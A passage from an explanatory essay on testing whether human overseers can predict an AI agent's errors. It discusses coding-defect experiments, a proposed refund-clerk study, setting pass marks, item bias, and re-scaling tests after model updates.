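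Participants were about as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through the session didn't make their confidence more accurate. This agrees with the finding that explanations can raise people's confidence in their predictions without making the predictions much better.

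Activity was also a poor guide. Participants did some checking beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of it could not have revealed the defect:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

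Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop was from cases where participants checked something to cases where they checked the right thing. In 23 cases, they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. Being able to predict the agent might help most at this step, because someone who expects it to mishandle refunds will think of testing a refund. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't measure whether participants could predict the agent.

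Skill at the task did matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, although with 36 people the study could have missed a moderate one. Researchers studying prediction and oversight therefore have to measure task skill, or they might mistake knowledge of Python for understanding of the agent.

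### Why two errors per person are too few

The coding experiment also shows how hard it is to measure how well an individual can oversee. The published counts imply that, of the 35 people with results for both silent defects, 6 fixed both, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If everyone had been equally good at fixing them, we would expect about 5, 18 and 12, which is almost the same.

The correlation between success on one defect and success on the other is only 0.11. The sample was small, so the interval is wide, from about −0.23 to 0.43. Differences in task difficulty probably lowered the correlation too, since participants fixed the defect in 75% of cases on the easiest task and 8% on the hardest. The link with programming skill suggests that participants did differ in ability. But a score based on two defects would have a reliability of only about 0.2, so even a perfect prediction test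 would correlate weakly with it.

By the Spearman-Brown formula, 20 defects per person would raise the reliability to about 0.7. That estimate is as rough as the correlation it comes from, but a study of individual overseers clearly needs many more errors per person than either of these experiments had.

### Would a test of failures do better?

A defender of prediction tests could reply that the apartment experiments measured the wrong kind of prediction. Their main measure of prediction used ten ordinary apartments, where anyone who knew the formula could do well without knowing where the model goes wrong. A test with many deviations would measure that knowledge. Rater B, who foresees 60% of the refund agent's deviations, should catch more errors than rater A, who foresees 20%, even though A is more accurate on random requests.

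Another reason the apartment experiments may have missed a benefit is that participants looked at every apartment, one at a time. A real overseer often has to choose which of hundreds of decisions to examine, and knowing where the agent tends to fail would help most with that choice.

The main objection is that people can predict an error without recognizing it as one. Anyone who had learned the two-feature formula could calculate that it gives $1,516,000 for the three-bathroom apartment, so they could get that item right on a prediction test and still accept the price. Adding more failures to the test doesn't solve this problem.

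A tester might use a two-part item to check whether a rater recognizes the agent's error. After predicting what the agent will do with the $400 claim, the rater says what it should do. The tester gives credit for foreseeing an error only if the rater predicts the refusal and says the agent should approve the claim.

Even this score might not predict how well someone oversees the agent. The warning in the fourth apartment experiment helped people correct mistakes without teaching them anything about the model, which suggests that part of oversight is noticing what is unusual. An overseer may know all the agent's weaknesses and still miss an error late in a dull shift. Overseers also have to deal with new failures that the test's author didn't know about and so couldn't include.

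### A study that could settle it

The question needs a study that measures prediction and oversight in the same people. For the refund agent, the study could recruit 250 shop clerks who know the policy but haven't used the agent, and proceed in four steps:

1. Every clerk takes tests of policy knowledge, general reasoning and AI literacy, then checks a batch of refund decisions made by a human. Their success at finding the human's errors serves as a baseline for attention and care.
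2. The researchers randomly assign half the clerks to study the agent's past decisions, including its errors. The other half spend the same time practicing the policy.
3. Every clerk takes a prediction test with 40 deviations and 40 policy-following cases, using two-part items.
4. A week later, every clerk oversees the agent for a shift. They see a list of 200 new decisions, 20 of them wrong, and have time to open 60. They can reverse any decision they open.

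The main outcome would be the number of wrong decisions the clerk reverses minus the number of correct decisions the clerk reverses. Counting only the errors caught would reward a clerk who reverses every decision. If a wrongful refusal costs the shop more than a wrongful approval, the researchers can weight the errors accordingly, as long as they choose the weights before collecting data.

Ten of the 20 errors should be of kinds that appeared in the training and the prediction test, and the other ten should be of new kinds. If high scorers catch more of both than low scorers do, they have probably learned something general about how the agent decides. If they catch more of only the familiar kinds, the test measures whether they know a list of failures, which is still useful but only as long as the list is complete.

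The main analysis would check whether clerks who foresee more errors on the test do better on the shift than clerks who foresee fewer but have the same baseline, training, policy knowledge, reasoning and AI literacy. A second analysis would use overall prediction accuracy instead of the score for foreseeing errors. If only the score for foreseeing errors predicts success on the shift, the reply about testing failures is right.

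The number of clerks needed depends heavily on how reliable the measures are. Suppose the true correlation, after accounting for everything else, is 0.30. If the prediction score and the oversight score each have a reliability of 0.7, the expected observed correlation is about 0.30 × √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.21, and the researchers would need about 180 clerks for an 80% chance of detecting it. If each clerk faced only two errors and the reliability of the oversight score fell to 0.2, the expected correlation would be 0.11 and the study would need more than 600 clerks.

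Recruiting 250 clerks would also make a negative result informative. If the observed correlation were zero, its interval would run from about −0.13 to 0.13. After allowing for unreliability, the employer could rule out a true correlation much above 0.18 and conclude that the test has little value for choosing overseers, however well it measures understanding.

The control measures need to be reliable too. Suppose policy knowledge is the only reason that prediction and oversight are related, and that it correlates at 0.5 with each. If the policy test has a reliability of 0.6, controlling for the test score still leaves a correlation of about 0.12 between prediction and oversight. The researchers could mistake this for an effect of understanding the agent. A longer policy test or a statistical model that allows for measurement error in the controls would reduce the problem.

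The random assignment in the second step addresses a problem that controls cannot fully remove. Conscientious clerks may try harder on both the test and the shift, which would make the scores correlate even if understanding the agent were useless. Because chance decides who studies the agent, the two groups should be about equally conscientious. If the clerks who studied it foresee more errors on the test and also catch more on the shift, the training caused both improvements. If only their test scores improve, the study will have repeated the apartment result, even though the test was designed to avoid it. With 125 clerks in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

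The results of a single study would apply to one agent and one kind of job. Refund decisions are easier to judge than most, since the policy determines which ones are wrong. A coding agent would make a good second case, because finding its errors takes more skill and people often don't know which check to run.

### What happens when an employer uses the scores

Evidence about consequences is the easiest kind for testers to neglect, because they can't collect it until someone starts using the test. Hossain and Nawmi left it for future research. A prediction test could have at least two harmful effects even if it passed every check above.

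People who do well on the test may become less careful. If the shop tells Ana that she understands the agent, she may trust her expectations and open fewer of its decisions. To test for this, researchers could tell a random half of the clerks their scores before the shift, then compare how many decisions each half opens and how many errors each half catches.

The other is that the test may narrow what overseers learn. Once clerks know that the test covers large claims and late returns, they will study those and may stop looking for anything else. The ten errors of new kinds would help reveal this. If clerks who prepared for the test catch more of the familiar errors but fewer of the new ones, the shop's oversight could get worse even as its overseers' scores go up.

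## Setting a pass mark and reusing the test after the model changes

An employer who uses a prediction test to decide who may oversee an AI system has to choose a pass mark, the lowest score that counts as good enough. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, write that there is no "true" pass mark to discover, because every method of setting one depends on someone's judgment. They also note that a pass mark is unnecessary if either passing someone who should fail or failing someone who should pass does no harm. For example, if the shop would use the refund test only to decide who gets an extra hour of training, it might as well train everyone, because the extra hour does no harm to people who don't need it.

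### Choosing the mark

In Angoff's method, judges imagine a borderline overseer, someone whose understanding is only just sufficient, and estimate that person's chance of getting each item right. The sum of these chances is the pass mark. If the judges expect this person to predict 90% of the refund test's 20 policy-following cases and 60% of its 20 deviations, the pass mark is 18 + 12 = 30 of 40, or 75%.

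Zieky and Perie suggest using 10 to 15 judges, who discuss their estimates and can then revise them. Judges who see the answers may think the items are easier than they are and set the mark too high. This risk is particularly relevant to prediction items, because the refusal of a $400 claim can look obvious to someone who already knows about it. Zieky and Perie therefore recommend having the judges take the test before they see the answers. They also advise that estimates for multiple-choice items should usually be no lower than the chance of guessing correctly. That advice doesn't suit deviations, because weak raters do worse than chance on them.

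The contrasting-groups method uses real people instead of an imagined one. Judges who don't know the test scores classify each person as qualified or unqualified, and the tester looks for the score at which half the people are qualified. For the refund test, managers could judge clerks after watching them oversee the agent for a few shifts. The results might look like this:

| Test score | Clerks | Qualified, according to managers | Share qualified |
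|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 60–69% | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 70–79% | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 80–89% | 42 | 28 | 67% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The pass mark would be about 75%. If passing an unqualified overseer does twice as much harm as failing a qualified one, the mark should be the score at which two-thirds of people are qualified, or about 85%. Zieky and Perie recommend at least 100 people in each group, and these invented figures just meet that minimum.

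This method also shows whether a pass mark is useful. If the share of qualified clerks didn't rise with the score, no mark could separate good overseers from bad ones.

*Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (2017) notes that different methods usually produce different pass marks. If the judges' estimates give 75% and the contrasting groups give 85%, the shop has to choose between them and should record its reasons.

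Whoever sets the pass mark also has to decide whether to use one mark or two. With a single mark of 30, a rater can pass by getting all 20 deviations right but only 10 of the policy-following cases, which means wrongly predicting a deviation in half the cases where the agent follows the policy. Separate marks of 18 and 12 would exclude that rater, but each score would be less reliable because it would come from only half the test.

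### Wrong passes near the mark

Suppose the pass mark is 30 of 40 and Ben's true score is 28, so he should fail. If the standard error is 6 percentage points (2.4 items), as in the earlier example, he has about a 27% chance of scoring 30 or more. If the shop lets him try three times, with new items each time, his chance of passing at least once is about 60%.

Raising the mark to 33 reduces Ben's chance of passing on a single attempt to about 3%. But a rater with a true score of 32, well above the original mark, would fail 58% of the time, up from 15%. Only a more reliable test can reduce wrong passes and wrong failures at once.

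Wrong passes can be common even when the test is fairly reliable. If candidates' true scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points, about 40% of those who score 30 or more have a true score below 75%. Most of them fall below 75% by only a few points, so the harm depends on how much worse they are as overseers.

### Items that are harder for one group

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that people from different groups have different chances of getting an item right even though their ability is the same. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish this from a real difference in ability. If native English speakers do better than other clerks on the refund test, they may understand the agent better. To find out whether an item shows DIF, the tester compares how native speakers and other clerks with the same score on the other items do on that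 item.

The table gives invented results for an item in which a customer complains that a coat's zipper "gave up the ghost".

| Score on the other items | Native English speakers correct | Other raters correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 22% |
| Middle | 60% | 39% |
| High | 80% | 63% |

At every level, native speakers have about 2.35 times the odds of a correct answer. The idiom is a likely cause, so the tester could replace it with "broke" and run the agent again on the new wording. With 100 raters in each group and about half of them correct, the tester would miss a difference as small as 0.5 logits more than half the time.

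Expertise could also make some items harder. Given what Yang and colleagues found about familiar subjects, experienced refund clerks might be worse than newcomers at predicting deviations. If this affected all 20 deviations, it would lower the experts' total scores, so matching people by total score would no longer match them by ability.

Wallin and Huang show the problem with five items. Three are fair, and the other two are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. A tester who assumes that the item with the 0.8-logit difference is fair, and uses it to compare the groups, will conclude that this group is 0.8 logits more able and that the three fair items are biased against it. That explanation fits the answers as well as the correct one does. Assuming that most items are fair gives the right result here, but that assumption could fail if half the test is affected.

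Differential item functioning (DIF) doesn't prove that an item is unfair. If experts foresee fewer of the agent's errors at work, their scores should reflect that, and removing those items would make the experts look better than they are. The tester has to decide whether the difference is part of the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Leaked items, coaching and help from another AI

Clerks who take the test may tell their colleagues what was on it. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) describes a way to monitor a pool of items, remove those that seem to have changed and replace them. In its simulations, the pool has 500 items and always includes at least five that nobody has seen, which help estimate the current test takers' ability.

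The shop could include five new items in every sitting. If scores rise on the old items but not on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. Five answers are too few to accuse any one clerk, but 60 clerks would provide 300 answers.

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists coaching among the long-recognized risks of human testing. Some coaching is useful, because a clerk who learns that the agent refuses large claims understands the agent better. Telling clerks to predict deviations more often because deviations make up half the test could also raise their scores, but it would make them worse at predicting how the agent handles ordinary requests.

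A rater who takes the test unsupervised could also ask another AI for the answers. In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether a small Llama model would comply with or refuse 400 borderline requests. Gemini was right 73% of the time without any explanation from the Llama model. Giving the refund test to a language model would similarly show how well a rater could do by copying its answers.

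Supervising the test is the simplest remedy. If overseers will have an AI assistant at work, the tester can reasonably allow it in the test, but the score will then measure the rater and the assistant together and may no longer apply once the assistant or the agent changes.

### When the developer updates the agent

Some AI models change weekly or even continuously, according to *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). An answer key covers only one version of a model. The paper also shows how much faulty keys and other item errors can affect rankings. Removing the 8.8% of items with errors from a set of math questions moved one AI model from ninth place to second among eleven.

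An update can also turn a person's experience with an AI into a disadvantage. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers decide whether objects were defective with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept its answer or pay to get the right one, and accepting a wrong answer cost them four times what accepting a correct one earned. They had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%.

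When the update only removed errors, workers earned more. When it also introduced errors in new places, they earned less than workers whose AI had stayed at 80%, until they learned the new pattern. The experiment measured earnings rather than predictions, and its AI was far simpler than a modern agent, but outdated expectations could mislead an overseer in the same way.

Suppose an update to the refund agent changes the answers to 8 of the 40 items. The agent now approves six large clothing claims that it used to wrongly refuse, and it wrongly refuses two gift returns that it used to approve. Ana knew the old agent well and got 32 items right, including seven of these eight. If she gives the same answers after the update, she gets only one of the eight right.

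| Rater | Score with the old key | Score with the new key |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, relying on what she knew about the old agent | 32 | 26 |
| Ana, after learning the new agent equally well | 26 | 32 |
| Someone who knows only the policy | 20 | 24 |

If Ana had kept up with the agent's changes, she would fail when scored with the old key. Her knowledge is outdated, so with the new key she scores only two points higher than someone who has never seen the agent. The update also left the test with 16 deviations and 24 policy-following cases, so the tester needs to replace some items to restore the balance.

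Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct decisions that the new model also gets right. On these items it is 18 of 20, or 0.9, even though a fifth of the answer key is out of date. The measure doesn't count errors that the update corrected, but a tester has to count them because they also change the key.

Overseers may not know that the agent has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) cites users' discussions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and complaints about the chatbot Replika as signs that people sometimes notice unannounced updates. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that users may also defer to a new version because they assume it is better. The shop should therefore record the agent's version with every score and tell overseers about updates.

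### Linking the old and new scales

The tester doesn't have to discard the whole test after an update:

1. Run the new agent on every item, with the same inputs, settings and number of runs as for the old key.
2. Find the items whose answers have changed. With 50 runs of each version, a change from 70% approvals to 50% is just large enough to distinguish from chance.
3. Keep the items with stable answers as anchors, which connect the old test to the new one.
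4. Write a new key for the changed items, add items to restore the balance, and pilot them together with the anchors on people who know the new agent.
5. Use the anchors to put the new difficulties and abilities on the old IRT scale.

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) calls the design in the fourth step "nonequivalent groups with anchor test", in which two different groups take different versions but both answer the anchors. It also distinguishes equating alternate forms of one test from linking distinct tests. A large update may require linking, since understanding the old agent and understanding the new one could be different abilities.

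Suppose the 32 anchors had an average difficulty of 0.2 logits in the old pilot and −0.1 in the new one. If the anchors haven't become easier, the new pilot group must be 0.3 logits more able than the old one. The tester adds 0.3 to all the new estimates, so a new item with a difficulty of 0.9 moves to 1.2 on the old scale.

An anchor can become harder even if its answer stays the same. The agent may still refuse a $400 toaster claim, but raters who have seen it approve $400 coats may now expect it to approve the toaster too. If that anchor becomes 1.5 logits harder, the anchors' average difficulty rises by about 0.05 logits with 32 anchors but by 0.3 with five.

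In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) limit this problem by linking the scales provisionally, removing the worst-fitting 10% of anchors, and repeating up to five times. The remaining anchors only have to be stable as a group. Across four quarters of data from the Duolingo English Test, their full method gave item difficulties that correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data, though each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test takers.

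A shop will have far fewer. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) calculates that with about five answers per item in each period, a tester could detect a change only if the share of correct answers rose from 50% to 92%. Using information from earlier tests sometimes helps. Kim, Livingston and Lewis (2011), whose abstract appears in NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), tried this with 50 or fewer people taking each new form. It improved the adjustment for a form about as hard as its reference form but worsened it for one that was much harder. A shop that can't repeat the pilot after an update can still correct the key and report the new scores, but it shouldn't compare them with the old ones.

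### Has the overseer changed, or has the model?

If Ana's score falls after an update, the anchors help explain why. If she does as well as before on the anchors but worse on the eight changed items, her knowledge is probably out of date. If she also does worse on the anchors while her colleagues don't, she may have forgotten what she knew or tried less hard.

A fall in everyone's scores is harder to interpret, because the anchors can't show whether the raters have become less able or the agent has become less predictable. To find out, the tester can randomly assign new clerks to study either the old agent or the new one, then test each group on random requests to the version it studied. If the second group does clearly worse after the same amount of study, the new agent is harder to predict. Repeated runs on the same requests can show whether that is because the new agent is less consistent.

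Scores can also rise without any change in the observer, as the *Self-CTRL* experiment from June 2026 shows. Pres and colleagues trained a Llama model to make its stated rules match its behavior. In one version, called behavior training, they rewarded responses that followed its stated rules. They then had the same Gemini model predict the Llama model's responses without seeing those rules.

| Training | Gemini's accuracy without the stated rules |
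|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Changing the rules to fit the behavior | 73.2% |
| Changing the behavior to fit the rules | 78.5% |
| Rewarding responses the model endorsed, without stating rules | 81.5% |

Behavior training added about 22 correct predictions out of 400. If the two sets of predictions are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the gain is −0.4 to 11.4 percentage points, so this result alone is weak evidence. The larger gain from training without stated rules makes chance a less likely explanation for the general pattern, but it suggests that following stated rules wasn't what made the model easier to predict. Pres and colleagues think the model's behavior moved toward a generic, well-aligned default that an outsider could already anticipate.

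This gain nearly disappeared when Gemini had the rules. The published results imply that its accuracy with the rules was about 71% before behavior training and 72% afterward. A tester could therefore conclude that the model had become more predictable or had hardly changed, depending on whether Gemini had the rules.

What happened with Gemini could also happen with human raters. If the refund agent starts following the policy more often, clerks who know only the policy will predict it better without having learned anything. Before crediting a training course with an improvement, the shop should check whether the reference predictors' scores also rose.

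### What employers can use the scores for

Comparing training programs is one of the best uses for a prediction test, because errors in individual scores largely average out. If the shop randomly assigns 60 clerks to each of two courses and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two averages has a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points. All the clerks should take the test at the same time, on the same version of the agent, with items that neither course taught.

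One course could describe how the agent tends to fail, while the other gives clerks only examples. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that people who saw such descriptions were quicker to learn when to override an AI in two of three tasks. The paper suggests that new descriptions could also help people adjust after an update, which a prediction test could check.

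An organization can also use the test to find behavior that many overseers fail to predict, or to decide whether overseers need retraining after a model update. It can share results with individuals to guide their study, since a wrong score does little harm when used this way and is easy to correct.

Current evidence doesn't support using a prediction test to license individual overseers or to dismiss those who fail. Too many people near the pass mark would get the wrong result, and high scores haven't yet been linked to better oversight. A license's expiry would also need to depend on the agent's version, because an update could make the holder's knowledge obsolete.
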